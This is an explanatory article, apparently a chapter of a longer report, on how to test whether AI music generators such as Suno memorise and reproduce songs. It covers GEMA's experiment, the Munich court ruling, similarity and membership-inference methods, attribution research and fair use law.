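If one track in a hundred is a close match, a tester who generates 352 tracks has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one, while a tester who generates eight has a chance of less than 8 per cent. The match for "Mambo No. 5" is therefore better evidence of frequent reproduction than the match for "Atemlos durch die Nacht". That comparison depends on why GEMA stopped when it did, since it may have made only four attempts at "Mambo No. 5" because it already had the match it wanted.

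Suno complained that GEMA had provoked the results with thousands of elaborate requests. LG München I called this "simply wrong", because only 338 of GEMA's 3,779 requests concerned the six songs. It treated the other 3,441 as irrelevant. Those requests would matter to anyone estimating how many songs Suno can reproduce, though they don't affect whether it reproduced "Forever Young". If GEMA tried a hundred songs and took the six best results to court, those six would overstate how often Suno reproduces a song.

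GEMA's *Audio samples* web page, where anyone can hear the tracks and compare the written melodies, also includes three hits by the German duo Modern Talking that aren't in the case.

The experiment shows that Suno could reproduce six well-known songs when someone supplied the lyrics. This finding holds even though the best tracks were selected, because Suno still had to produce them. But the experiment doesn't show how often Suno does this, or whether it could do the same with a little-known song.

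### Whether the words dictated the tune

Suno blamed the likeness on GEMA's requests. It argued that a lyric's syllable count and stress pattern force a certain rhythm and melodic outline, and that the style label narrows the possibilities further.

LG München I replied that words leave most of the music open. A stressed syllable usually falls on a strong beat, so the words affect the length and placement of the notes. But they don't determine the pitches, chords or speed, and a singer can perform the same text as a slow ballad or a fast dance song. The words of "Amazing Grace" support the court's view because they also fit the completely different tune of "The House of the Rising Sun".

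Suno still has a point about rhythm. If the words largely determine the rhythm, a matching rhythm is weak evidence, so a tester should concentrate on pitch. A match of only a few pitches can also mislead. All ten of the labels' "Great Balls of Fire" tracks make a large leap up to the word "great", as Jerry Lee Lewis's recording does, but many composers would put such an exclamation on a high note. A whole verse of matching pitches is much harder to explain this way.

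Suno also said that people don't normally paste in the lyrics of existing songs. The lyrics were the main difference between GEMA's request for "Forever Young" and a typical one. In its first answer to the record labels, Suno (2024) gave a request for upbeat but somber synth-pop in an early 1980s style as a typical example, and GEMA's style label for the song was close to that.

Lyrics are an unusually specific cue and probably made reproduction much more likely, which limits what we can conclude from the experiment about ordinary use. But the lyrics alone don't explain the match. A model that had never learned from any version of "Forever Young" could still set the words to music, but it would be unlikely to produce Alphaville's tune.

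### How likely is a match by chance?

A rough calculation shows why luck alone is a poor explanation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a melody has 20 notes and that three pitches are plausible for each one. The number of possible melodies is

3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401

or about 3.5 billion. If a generator picked among them at random, the chance that any of 676 tracks would match one particular melody would be about one in five million.

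Real melodies are far more predictable than this. Notes often repeat or move to a neighbouring pitch, they tend to fit the chord underneath, and phrases often end on the home note of the key. Songwriters also reuse phrases within a song, so once a generator has the first line it may have most of the third. If these habits cut the number of plausible pitches from three to an average of 1.5, the number of melodies falls to

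1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,325

and the chance of at least one match among 676 tracks rises to about 18 per cent. A small change in an invented number has turned a near-impossibility into something that could easily happen.

A longer match makes chance implausible again. With 60 notes and the same 1.5 choices per note, there are about 37 billion possible melodies, and the odds against a match in 676 tracks are about 54 million to one. LG München I ruled out chance partly because the matching passages were long and complex, and Suno hadn't claimed they matched by chance.

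Suno had instead pointed to general patterns learned from its training data. A model trained on thousands of disco songs doesn't produce notes at random, and those patterns may lead it towards a typical disco tune. The tester has to measure how often that happens, using songs that the model can't have learned, because a formula with guessed numbers can't give a reliable answer.

### How software compares two songs

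Researchers use software to find likely matches between songs because nobody can listen to millions of them, and because people are easily influenced by what they expect to hear.

A simple melody measure treats a tune as a list of notes and counts the changes needed to turn one list into another:

distance = (notes changed + notes removed + notes added) / notes in the original

If a generated melody matches a 20-note original except for two changed notes and one missing note, the distance is 3/20, or 0.15. A tester can compare the steps between notes instead of the notes themselves, so that a change of key doesn't affect the distance.

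A small distance could still mean that both songs use a common phrase. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025), a paper on a system that composes notes rather than audio, checks for this by finding the two training melodies closest to each new one. If the nearest is at a distance of 0.15 and the next at 0.60, the system has probably copied the nearest. If the distances are 0.15 and 0.18, the tune may be a phrase that many songs share.

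This rule could fail for hits, because the training dataset may contain several versions of the same hit. The second-nearest melody would then also be very close, and the tester would dismiss the match as commonplace. The tester can avoid this by grouping all versions of a composition before comparing distances.

Measuring the notes in a recording also requires software to identify them first, and that software makes mistakes. Version identification avoids this step. Developers train a model on pairs of recordings of the same composition, such as an original and a cover, so that it gives both similar embeddings even when the singer, key or speed differs. This suits a case like GEMA's, in which the output had the same tune but a different voice.

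Audio measures compare the sound itself. A common one uses mel spectrograms, whose frequency scale roughly follows human hearing. An audio measure might detect a copied producer tag, which has no melody to compare, but it could miss a familiar tune in a new arrangement. To catch both kinds of copying, a tester needs to use melody measures as well.

### What studies of other models found

*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) notes that few developers test whether their systems reproduce training music. Most published tests are of research systems and models that anyone can download.

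One of the most detailed tests is from Neutune, a company in Seoul. In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the company's own generator, MixAudio. It works from recordings rather than written requests and produces stems, the separate instrumental parts of a track. They generated 994 stems, half from inputs used in training and half from tracks that were not. They then used four search programs to search the training dataset for the closest match to each stem.

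The researchers set each program's threshold so that it flagged the top 5 per cent of stems from the unseen tracks, then applied the same threshold to the others. Together the programs flagged 171 stems. Three listeners compared each one with its supposed match, without knowing which program had flagged it, and confirmed 32 matches.

Only one of the 32 clearly reproduced a training recording that the model hadn't received as input. For the other 31, the training dataset held a second copy of the input recording, so the listeners couldn't tell whether MixAudio had followed its input or reproduced something from training. The clear cases are therefore one in 994, or about 0.1 per cent.

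The figure is reassuring about MixAudio, but it isn't a reliable guide to Suno. MixAudio doesn't generate singing or accept lyrics as a prompt, and Kim and colleagues didn't check its bass and drum parts. They expect that adding vocals and lyrics would lead to more copied compositions.

The study is more useful as a comparison of detection methods. The researchers tested the four search programs and two older methods that compare audio tokens on the 171 stems. The table omits MERT, a general sound measure that missed most of the confirmed matches.

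| Method | What it compares | Confirmed matches found (of 32) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| musicDNA | Composition | 29 | 30 |
| CLEWS | Composition | 22 | 38 |
| CLAP | General sound | 1 | 55 |
| Token test from MusicLM | Overall mix of tokens | 1 | 33 |
| Token test from MusicGen | Exact sequence of tokens | 0 | 4 |

CLAP mostly flagged stems that were similar only in tone colour. A developer who used only CLAP would have found almost no copying and might have concluded that there was none. Even musicDNA was wrong about half the time, so people still have to listen to whatever the software finds.

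musicDNA's lead calls for caution because Neutune developed the method and the three listeners co-wrote the paper. The pool also left out any copy that all four search programs missed. The researchers found no case of a composition copied with a different sound, the kind of copying GEMA alleges, so the study didn't test how well any method detects it.

*YuE* (2025), a paper on an open model that does generate singing, reports a test closer to GEMA's. The developers gave the model original lyrics and 30 seconds of audio, which they thought was especially likely to cause copying. They compared 1,200 generated samples with 1,200 training examples, using software that recognises melodies across whole songs. The most similar pairs were much less alike than known cover versions, and the developers concluded that YuE creates original music rather than memorising entire songs.

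The developers' method could easily have missed occasional copying. Comparing every generated sample with every training example gives 1.44 million pairs, and they looked at the top 1 per cent, or 14,400. If 100 of the generated samples had been near copies of their originals, those pairs would have made up only 0.7 per cent of that group and barely changed the overall pattern. Software that scores whole songs could also miss a copied chorus in an otherwise new song. The result is good evidence that YuE doesn't copy most of the time, but it doesn't rule out the occasional copying that would concern a songwriter.

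Some songs are also more likely to be reproduced than others. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026), a paper on models that turn lyrics into songs, cites research on other kinds of generative AI showing that duplicates in the training data increase copying and that very specific descriptions can trigger it. GEMA's experiment probably involved both, since its six songs are hits that exist online in many versions, and the full lyrics are a very specific description. The paper also notes that the makers of ACE-Step, another open song generator, warn users about "unintentional copyright infringement".

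### Designing a fairer test

A tester can answer most objections to GEMA's experiment by deciding on the method in advance and applying it to more than one song. The most important addition is a set of control songs that came out after the model was trained, which for Suno's version 4 means songs that first went online in 2025 or later. The controls should resemble the target in style and length, and they shouldn't borrow an older tune. A songwriter could also use unreleased songs, as long as no recording of them has been online.

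The tester then makes the same number of requests for every song, say 20, and keeps every track. For each song, the tester records the highest melody similarity between the original and any of its 40 tracks. Picking the best track no longer gives the target an unfair advantage, because the tester does the same for the controls. With m controls, and if the target is no different from them,

P(the target scores highest by chance) = 1 / (m + 1)

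With 19 controls, the target has a 5 per cent chance of coming first by luck. If it comes first by a wide margin, the lyrics and genre conventions are unlikely to be the reason, since both affect the controls too.

Testing 20 songs with 20 requests each is manageable. At two tracks per request, it would produce 800 tracks, and the court documents describe a Suno subscription that allows 2,000 a month for $24 to $30. The tester should save the model version, the date, the exact request and both tracks each time, because the company may change or withdraw the model.

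A tester can check Suno's argument about syllables more directly by writing new lyrics with the same syllable count and stresses as the original, then repeating the requests. If syllables and stresses were enough to produce the tune, it should appear about as often with the new words. If it appears only with the original words, the model has most likely learned to connect those words with that melody. If it appears with both, the title or style label may be causing it, and the tester could change those next.

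Blind listening tests are harder to run with songs than with instrumental music, because familiar words reveal which song the tester has in mind. One solution is to play both melodies on the same plain instrument, without the words. Mixing the suspected matches with randomly paired tracks also keeps listeners from assuming that every pair is suspicious. Kim and colleagues hid which program had flagged each stem, but their listeners knew that every stem had been flagged. In Munich, the judges listened to the originals and the tracks GEMA had chosen in open court, which is a reasonable way to decide a case but isn't a blind test.

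The test should include a melody measure and an audio measure as well as the listeners' judgments. A melody score that is high compared with the controls, together with a low audio score, suggests that the model reproduced the composition with a new performance. If both scores are high compared with the controls, the model may have reproduced some of the recording as well.

Suno says it now blocks copyrighted lyrics and restricts the use of artists' names, so a tester may not be able to repeat GEMA's requests exactly. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* reports that lyric filters in song generators are incomplete. A blocked request does not show whether the model could reproduce the song.

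Even a well-designed test can miss a song the model can reproduce. Kim and colleagues reran their one clear case of copying with its original inputs, and the model reproduced the recording in all eight attempts. It did so in none of the eight attempts where they left out the accompanying music.

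## How a song can be stored in a model and traced from its output

A model often reproduces memorised music only when given a cue, such as the accompaniment that MixAudio needed. A specific enough input can make one song's notes far more likely than any others.

### How training stores a song

A model can most easily lower its training penalty, −ln p, by learning patterns that many recordings share. Most disco tracks have a kick drum on every beat, for instance, so learning this improves the predictions for thousands of songs. But that pattern doesn't help the model predict the tune of "Daddy Cool". Learning the tune requires parameter changes that help with almost no other song.

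How far this goes depends largely on repetition. A song with a single copy among two million recordings pulls the parameters towards its own tune once in each pass through the data, and the other recordings partly undo the change. A song with 200 copies pulls 200 times. Roughly,

total reduction in penalty = number of copies × reduction per copy

so a model can lower its overall penalty much more by memorising a song with many copies. LG München I also names repetition as the suspected cause of memorisation, citing a study of models that write computer code.

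A model can memorise a song even when the copies it trains on aren't identical. Covers and live versions of a hit differ in singer, speed and sound, but the melody and words are mostly the same, so training should reinforce the composition more strongly than any one recording. That would explain why GEMA got familiar tunes with unfamiliar voices. Developers also can't prevent memorisation just by deleting duplicate files, because a filter for identical audio will keep the covers.

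Audio diffusion models memorise more as their training dataset shrinks, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*. A generator trained on a small licensed catalogue could therefore memorise a larger share of its songs than one trained on most of the open internet.

### How a lyric calls up a tune

In Suno's training bundles, a label such as "disco" was attached to many recordings, so it leads the model only to a general style. The full lyrics of "Forever Young" were probably attached only to versions of that song, so they lead the model to its tune.

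Suno described much the same process in a brief to the Munich court in February 2026. It said that training data can contain several variations of a work, which strengthen the learned links between details such as the lyrics and musical properties such as key and rhythm. If a user enters details that are rare in the dataset, Suno said, the output will tend to have similar musical properties. Suno offered this as an innocent explanation, arguing that the model had learned statistics and stored nothing, but the description also fits how someone could retrieve a memorised tune.

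In *Bob's Confetti*, Roh, Novack and colleagues (2025) gave original lyrics to YuE, the open song generator, and got music close to the originals even without describing the style. In a test with "海阔天空" ("Boundless Oceans, Vast Skies") by the Hong Kong band Beyond, the result scored 0.95 for melody and 0.92 for rhythm, and matching the genre made little difference. The scores are only a rough guide because they came from an AI model that judges audio.

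Roh and colleagues also wrote nonsense lyrics that kept the sound, rhyme and rhythm of the originals. The paper's title is one example, replacing "mom's spaghetti" from Eminem's "Lose Yourself". As LG München I noted, Suno was particularly good at generating music close to the original song from such lyrics. The model must therefore have linked the tune to the sound of the syllables, at least in part. A filter that blocks only a song's exact words won't catch these lyrics.

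It isn't known which parameters let a music model copy a song. *Ghost in the Encoder* notes that researchers haven't yet dissected the mechanisms behind this copying. The account above fits how the models behave, but nobody has traced "Forever Young" through the internals of Suno's models.

A memorised song also won't appear every time, because the system chooses among likely tokens at random. Suppose that a tune has 20 notes and the model gives the right note a probability q at each step. The chance of getting the whole tune is

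q²⁰

which is about one in a million if q is 0.5, 12 per cent if it is 0.9 and 54 per cent if it is 0.97. Real generators predict tokens instead of notes, and one wrong note needn't ruin a tune. Still, a moderate rise in certainty at each step can turn a song that would practically never appear into one that appears within a few attempts. So when the same request produces a close copy once and something different the next time, the variation isn't evidence that the model hasn't memorised the song.

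### Suno's one per cent

Suno told the Munich court that its model's parameters encoded only general patterns and were mathematically too small to hold even 1 per cent of the training data. Suno also asked why the model, if it had stored a small selection of songs, would have stored these six.

The first argument fails even if Suno's figure is right. The leaked code listed about two million clips from YouTube Music, and 1 per cent of that is 20,000. For ten million recordings, it would be 100,000. Six famous songs could easily fall within either limit. The figure does rule out the model being a compressed library of everything Suno collected, but LG München I pointed out that GEMA had never claimed it was.

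Suno's figure also concerned exact or nearly exact storage, which takes far more space than a recognisable tune. At the illustrative rate of 4,000 bits per second, a song's audio tokens take up about 100 kilobytes, so 20,000 songs would take up two gigabytes, the size of a model with a billion two-byte parameters. A melody of 300 notes, at two bytes per note for pitch and length, would take up only 600 bytes, and six such melodies 3,600. A model doesn't store notes this neatly, and most of its parameters serve other purposes, but six tunes are small enough that lack of space is no reason to doubt it holds them.

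Much of the dispute was about definitions. Suno wanted to reserve "regurgitation" for exact copies. It called outputs that only resemble a training song "memorisation effects" and said these don't prove memorisation. LG München I required the model to have taken in some of a song's content, beyond patterns and correlations, but the content could be incomplete and inexact. The court's definition suits music better because every song loses detail when a developer converts it into tokens. If only exact copies counted, almost no song would count as memorised.

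Nor do general patterns exclude memorised songs. The same set of parameters can encode how disco usually sounds and how "Daddy Cool" goes.

The court held that GEMA didn't have to answer Suno's question of why the model would store these six songs. A good explanation is that all six are hits with many versions online, and training should reinforce such songs most. Suno also assumed that the model stored only these six, but GEMA picked them, and the model may have memorised many others.

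More direct evidence was within reach. Suno asked the court to appoint an expert on whether the model had stored the songs. The court refused, partly because it considered the status of the parameters a legal question and partly because Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation for the outputs. That may be sound procedure, but an expert with access to the model could have measured how confidently it predicts "Forever Young". The usual measure is perplexity:

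perplexity = exp(average of −ln p over all tokens)

A perplexity of 1 means the model is completely certain, while 100 means it is as unsure as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. If the perplexity for "Forever Young" had been far lower than for similar songs that Suno had never used, that would have been strong evidence of memorisation, without any need to argue about GEMA's requests. The judgment mentions this kind of measurement as a way to detect memorised content.

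### What a membership test measures

The same measurement can serve as a simple membership test, which checks whether a developer trained a model on a recording rather than whether the model can reproduce it. The tester sets a threshold and flags every song with a penalty below it.

This can mislead, because a repetitive dance track is easy to predict even if the model has never processed it, while an experimental piece may be hard to predict even after training. The problem seems worse for audio. *Membership Inference Attack Against Music Diffusion Models via Generative Manifold Perturbation* (2026) notes that recent studies have cast doubt on whether the usual signals of memorisation work for sound. It proposes measuring how much a tester has to disturb the model's internal calculations before the generated music gets noticeably worse. Training songs should withstand more disturbance because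 the model generates them more stably. The researchers tested this on two diffusion models, using piano performances and songs from the Free Music Archive.

Both methods need access that Suno and Udio don't give the public. The first requires the probabilities the model assigns to each token, and the second requires control over the model while it generates. Someone with only an ordinary account can only analyze finished tracks.

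Results for that situation have mostly been poor. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* (Chow, Samiullah and colleagues, 2025) tested MuseGAN, an older system that composes several instrumental parts. Judging single pieces by how closely the system's output resembled them worked little better than guessing. Proboszcz and colleagues (2025) got similar results for single recordings on AudioLDM2, a large audio generator, and better ones on TANGO, a smaller model. Both results are reported here from the summary in *Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

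### A test with 98.6 per cent accuracy

Liu and colleagues report far better results with their own method. They use software to write a description of the song in question, give that description to the generator, and convert the original and the generated track into embeddings. A small neural network, which they call an auditor, then predicts from the pair whether the song was in the training dataset. They train the auditor on other generators whose training data is public.

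They tested it on AudioLDM2, Stable Audio Open and Mustango, with about 1,000 training songs for each. On Stable Audio Open, the best version was right 98.6 per cent of the time. It missed 1 per cent of the training songs and wrongly flagged 1.9 per cent of the others.

The training songs were existing recordings from public datasets, but Liu and colleagues made the comparison songs with Jam, another AI generator, so that both groups would match in genre and instruments. An auditor could therefore get nearly every answer right just by telling Jam's output from ordinary recordings. Such an auditor would flag any ordinary recording as a training song, even one that no developer had ever used.

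There are signs that this happened. The best encoder was DAC, which captures fine acoustic detail that might reveal a track as AI-made. For AudioLDM2, an auditor trained on only ten pairs of examples was 96.6 per cent accurate. Yet when the researchers used Google's Gemini to score how similar each generated track was to the original, the training songs averaged 7.44 out of 10 and the others 6.94, a small difference for a test that is supposed to depend on this similarity.

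It is unclear how Liu and colleagues chose their 1,000 "training songs". They describe a random sample from the Free Music Archive dataset, but Stability AI used only about 13 per cent of that dataset for Stable Audio Open. If the sample came from the whole dataset, only about 130 of the songs would have been used in training, and the auditor could have reached 98.6 per cent only by detecting something else. But the paper also says that every song had to be documented as training data, so Liu and colleagues may have used Stability AI's list.

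They acknowledge that part of the signal may depend on how they made the comparison songs. Stability AI's list allows a better comparison, because it divides the archive into songs the company used and about 92,700 that it didn't. Until someone runs a comparison like that, the 98.6 per cent figure is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a musician's own song.

### How much a positive result proves

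Even a good membership test can mislead if few of the songs were in the training dataset to begin with. Suppose that a test catches 80 per cent of training songs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. If π is the share of candidate songs that the developer used, then

P(used | flagged) = 0.80π / (0.80π + 0.05(1 − π))

If the developer used 500 of 1,000 candidate songs, the test flags 400 of those and 25 of the others, so a flagged song has a 94 per cent chance of having been used. If the developer used only 100, the test flags 80 of those and 45 of the others, and the chance falls to 64 per cent. If the developer used only 10, the chance is 14 per cent.

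This test multiplies the odds that a song was used in training by 0.80/0.05, or 16, compared with 1.5 in the invented example of an AI Watchdog match. A test that barely beats guessing might flag 6 per cent of training songs and 5 per cent of others. It would multiply the odds by only 1.2, which raises an even chance to about 55 per cent.

A membership test adds almost nothing when the song is famous and the model is Suno's, because the company's statement to the American court already makes it very likely that Suno trained on the song. These tests would be most useful for obscure songs and for companies that have said little about their training data. But obscure songs are also likely to be the hardest to detect, since the dataset probably contains only one copy of each.

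A musician with a large catalogue can combine weak results. Proboszcz and colleagues improved their detection by testing whole sets of recordings together. Suppose that training songs score higher than unused songs by d standard deviations on average, and that a tester compares n songs with n similar songs that the developer can't have used. The difference between the two averages, measured in standard errors, is about

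z = d × √(n/2)

With d = 0.1, testing one song reveals nothing, and testing 100 songs gives a z of only 0.7. With 800 songs, z reaches 2, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. A record label could therefore run such a test far more easily than a songwriter with twelve songs. The result would still apply to the label's catalogue as a whole, not to any particular recording.

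### Attribution by similarity

Attribution asks which training songs most influenced a particular output. The ideal experiment would be to train the model again without one song and see how the output's penalty changes:

influence = penalty without the song − penalty with it

With a dataset of 115,000 songs, this would mean training 115,000 extra models, so researchers use shortcuts.

The method that needs the least computing converts the output and the training songs into embeddings and ranks the songs by similarity. It needs no access to the generator, only its output and a collection of candidate songs. *ARIA* (Han, Panahi and Tatar, 2026) examines what three encoders respond to when they rank songs this way. MERT's rankings followed tone colour closely and harmony less so. CLAP's followed both more loosely, and those of CLEWS, which was trained to recognise cover versions, didn't closely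 follow any single musical feature. The researchers conclude that such rankings show what an encoder is sensitive to, not how the training data influenced the generator. The calculation doesn't use the generator's parameters, so a song that the developer never used could easily rank first.

### Attribution by influence estimates

A second approach uses the model's gradients. The gradient for a piece of music is a list of how much its penalty would change with a small change in each parameter. If a training song and an output have similar gradients, then training on the song probably also made the output more likely. In the simplest version, the score is

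score = g(song) · g(output)

where g is the gradient. More elaborate methods, such as one called TRAK, adjust this score to take account of the rest of the training data.

Han, Panahi and Tatar compared four methods on a small model trained on piano music. They could check the methods' scores against what happened when songs were left out because other researchers had retrained the model many times on different parts of the dataset. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, TRAK reached 0.318 and the other three were between 0.089 and 0.149. Even TRAK was only a rough guide to the actual effect, and the model was far simpler than Suno's.

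They then tried several methods on a system modelled on MusicLM and trained on the Free Music Archive. Retraining the system to check the scores would have taken too much computing power, but some failures were obvious. In one of the model's three stages, a method called Grad-Cos ranked the training songs in almost the same order for all 7,148 pieces of music they tested, so it would have listed the same songs as the main influences on a folk ballad and a techno track.

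The same research group looked into this problem in November 2026. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, took two music models, MusicGen and InspireMusic, in two sizes each, and trained them further on 10,000 songs from the MTG-Jamendo dataset. They generated 480 tracks and split each influence score into three parts:

score = influence on all outputs + influence on a group of outputs + influence on this output

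The first part accounted for between 1.4 and 65 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the method and model, compared with the 0.2 per cent expected by chance. So a song with a high score may have shaped everything the model makes and have no special connection to the track in question.

To test the scores, the researchers removed the 3,000 highest-scoring segments, a tenth of the total, and trained the models again. In every case the outputs concerned became less likely than after a random removal of the same size, so the scores do detect real influence. But the removal lowered the probability of each token by only about 2 per cent at most. Both models had also been trained on other music before the experiment, and the scores can't measure that music's influence.

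### Sony's unlearning experiment

The third approach is to make a model forget something and see what else it gets worse at. Choi, Koo and colleagues at Sony AI, which belongs to the same group as Sony Music, ran the best-known test of this on music in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (2025). They trained their own text-to-music diffusion model on 115,000 tracks totalling about 4,356 hours.

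Forgetting each of the 115,000 tracks in turn would take far too long, so the team reversed the question. They made the model forget the generated track once, then measured how much worse it became at each training track:

score = penalty on the training track after forgetting − penalty before

The idea is that if making the model forget an output also makes it worse at modelling a particular song, that song probably helped to produce the output. To preserve what else the model has learned, the method limits how much it changes the parameters that matter for the rest of the data. The quality of the model's music hardly changed afterwards.

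The team first tested the method on 40 training tracks. They made the model forget one track and checked whether that track ranked first. With the best settings, it always did. But short tracks are padded with silence to fill two minutes, and with settings that made the model forget the silence too, the right track fell to about 6,616th place on average.

This was an easy test, because the "output" was itself a training track. The team compares it to the model generating an exact duplicate. For a new song that draws a little on thousands of others, nobody knows the right answer. Choi and colleagues generated 16 new tracks and compared how unlearning and other methods ranked the training songs for each. Unlearning's rankings had a correlation of 0.56 with those of a method that measures similarity inside the model, 0.46 with CLAP and 0.32 with CLEWS. Unlearning therefore partly agrees with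 similarity, but to learn which is right where they differ, the team would have had to retrain the model without the top-ranked songs.

Complete Music Update (2026), a music-industry news service, made a similar point after the newspaper Nikkei covered the research. It called the gap between Nikkei's headline and what the paper demonstrates "fairly big".

Computing time is another obstacle. For each generated track, the unlearning takes 20 minutes on a powerful graphics chip, and checking all the training tracks takes another five hours on eight such chips, or about 40 chip-hours in total. If computing time grows in proportion to the dataset, a company with 20 million recordings would need roughly 7,000 chip-hours to trace a single song. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026), a newer paper, recommends using consistent noise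 in the comparisons to make the scores more reliable, since random differences in the noise can look like influence.

### Resemblance and influence

A listener who hears an old song in a new track has found a resemblance. Establishing influence requires showing that the track would have been different, or at least less likely, without the old song in the training data. Resemblance and influence often occur together when a model copies, but either can occur without the other.

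An AI-generated song can copy a recording that wasn't in the model's training data. In January 2026, the folk musician Murphy Campbell found AI-generated covers of her performances on Spotify under her name. According to Han, Panahi and Tatar, the covers were derived from her YouTube videos. If someone made them by uploading her recordings to a generator as samples, they would resemble her music whether or not any company had trained a model on it.

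It is probably much more common for a training song to influence a track that doesn't resemble it. A model learns what a snare drum sounds like from thousands of songs, and all of them slightly affect every track it generates with a snare drum. Genre is also a poor guide to influence. When Han, Liu and colleagues grouped generated tracks by which training songs had influenced them, two tracks in the same group shared a genre at most 20 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent by chance. They also cite earlier research in which some training songs that resembled an output had made the model less likely to produce it.

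Measuring a song's influence by removing it is also unreliable when the dataset contains many versions of that song. If a dataset has 200 versions of a hit and the model reproduces the tune, removing one version would change almost nothing, because 199 would remain. Each version could then have a measured influence close to zero, even though the output depends entirely on the 200 together. This kind of attribution is therefore most misleading for the songs a model is most likely to have memorised, unless the tester removes every version at once. Sony's reversed method should work better, since making the model forget the output ought to make it worse at all 200.

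### What an outsider can do

| Method | What the tester needs | What a clear positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing outputs with a song | An account with the generator | The model can reproduce the song |
| Membership test on outputs | An account, and similar songs that the developer can't have used | The developer probably trained on the catalogue tested |
| Embedding similarity | Outputs and a collection of candidate songs | The songs resemble each other |
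| Membership test on probabilities | The model's token probabilities, and similar unused songs | The developer trained on the song |
| Influence estimates or unlearning | The model's parameters, the training recordings and a lot of computing power | The song influenced the output |

A musician without access to the model can use only the first three. The first is still the most convincing, provided the tester uses control songs. Embedding similarity can help find possible sources of a suspicious track, but the tester then has to compare the melodies and look for separate evidence that the company had those songs.

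Anyone who wants to try a membership test should first check that it works on Stable Audio Open, whose training data is public. The test should separate the archive songs that Stability AI credits from similar archive songs that the company didn't use. If it can't, there's no reason to trust its results for Suno. Passing doesn't guarantee that the test would work on a much larger model, but it would rule out the kind of confusion that affects the 98.6 per cent figure.

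Musicians who sue can ask the company for more evidence. If an audio fingerprint has already matched their song to a file in the company's training data, a membership test adds little. It would be more useful to ask for the model's perplexity on their song and on similar songs released after training. Measuring perplexity takes a tiny fraction of the computing power that attribution does. Low perplexity on their song alone would suggest that the model has memorised it, even if nobody has found a prompt that makes the model reproduce it.

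## Whether copying songs for training is lawful

Showing that a company trained on a song doesn't settle whether it broke the law. The company obtains the audio, copies it for training, may end up storing the song in the model's parameters, and may deliver a similar track to a user. Courts judge these four acts separately, so a company can win on one and lose on another.

Whether copying is lawful also depends on where it happened, because courts normally apply the law of that country. Suno trained its models in the United States and offered them in Germany. When GEMA sued, the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) therefore had to apply American law to the training and German law to the model and its output. Its judgment of 31 July 2026 covers all four acts, and GEMA won on nearly everything.

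| Act | Suno's argument | What the Munich court decided |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the audio from YouTube | YouTube's protection limits copying, not access | Suno got around an effective protection and had no lawful access to the files |
| Copying it for training in the US | Fair use | Suno must stop |
| Holding the song in a model on German servers | The model contains statistics, not songs | The model contains an unlawful copy |
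| Delivering a similar track | The user is responsible | Suno is responsible |

The judgment is in German, but *Unofficial English translation of Munich Regional Court's decision in GEMA v. Suno* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) links to a machine translation.

### Taking the audio from YouTube

In the United States, downloading a song makes a copy, which may or may not be fair use. Getting around a technical lock to download it can be a separate violation under section 1201 of the copyright statute. Suno could therefore win on fair use and still owe money for how it obtained the music.

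Section 1201 makes it illegal to get around a lock that controls access to a work, such as a password on a subscription service. If a lock only stops people from copying a work they can already access, the statute bans selling tools that defeat the lock, but not defeating it. Congress made this distinction partly to leave room for copying that counts as fair use.

YouTube's rolling cipher is hard to classify as either an access control or a copy control. Suno argues that it must be a copy control, because anyone can already play "Forever Young" on YouTube for free. The record labels reply that visitors have access only to a stream, and that the cipher keeps them from getting the file. Both descriptions fit how YouTube works, so much depends on whether access to a work means being able to hear the song or being able to get the file.

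A federal judge in Connecticut sided with the record industry in 2022, when he dismissed a suit by Yout, a stream-ripping company that wanted a court to declare its service legal. Yout appealed to a court whose rulings bind the New York court hearing Sony's cases against Udio, but not the Massachusetts court hearing the labels' cases against Suno.

The New York court refused to dismiss Sony's case, and Udio then filed its answer in April 2026. In August, Judge Saylor in Massachusetts let Universal and Sony pursue the YouTube accusation against Suno. Neither decision establishes that a company broke section 1201, and the labels still have to prove how the downloading tools work.

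Suno told the Munich court (LG München I) that the cipher was a copy control because it serves to prevent unauthorised downloading. That description helps Suno under section 1201, but it hurt Suno in Munich because German law protects copy controls too. The court found that YouTube offers songs for listening, that the cipher is there to stop downloads, and that Suno had therefore obtained the files unlawfully. Suno also objected that a control it had managed to defeat couldn't be "effective", as the German statute requires. The court answered that a control nobody could defeat wouldn't need legal protection.

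An American court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes. Fair use is a defence to infringement, so a ruling on it can decide 60 times as much money per song as a ruling on circumvention.

### The four fair use factors

Fair use permits some copying without the owner's consent. A judge weighs four factors together, with no set formula, and the company has to prove that its copying qualifies. The parties in Munich argued over all four factors, and their arguments are a good guide to how the factors apply to music.

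Judges first consider the purpose of the copying, asking whether it was commercial and whether it was "transformative", meaning that it served a new purpose instead of replacing the original. Suno says it copied recordings to extract information about style and structure, and never to let anyone listen to them. GEMA says Suno turned songs into competing songs, some of them close copies. A judge's view of this factor may depend on whether they focus on the training, as Suno does, or on the finished product, as GEMA does.

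The next factor, the nature of the work, favours musicians because creative works get more protection than factual ones. Suno points out that the songs were already published, but that doesn't make them less creative. Courts rarely decide a case on this factor.

On the amount copied, GEMA can argue that Suno copied whole recordings, and Suno can respond that it needed to. American courts have accepted the copying of whole works when the purpose required it. They also consider how much of the work reaches the public, so a generator that reproduces a chorus is in a weaker position than one that doesn't.

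The effect on the market is probably the most important factor for music. People might listen to a generated copy instead of the original, but Suno says GEMA hasn't shown that anyone does. Musicians also lose the fee a company would have paid for a training licence. Suno says American law doesn't count that loss, because an owner is entitled to a fee only if the use needed permission.

Generated music could also harm musicians without copying any particular song, a form of harm known as market dilution. Streaming services commonly pay artists from a shared pool:

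payment = pool × artist's plays / all plays

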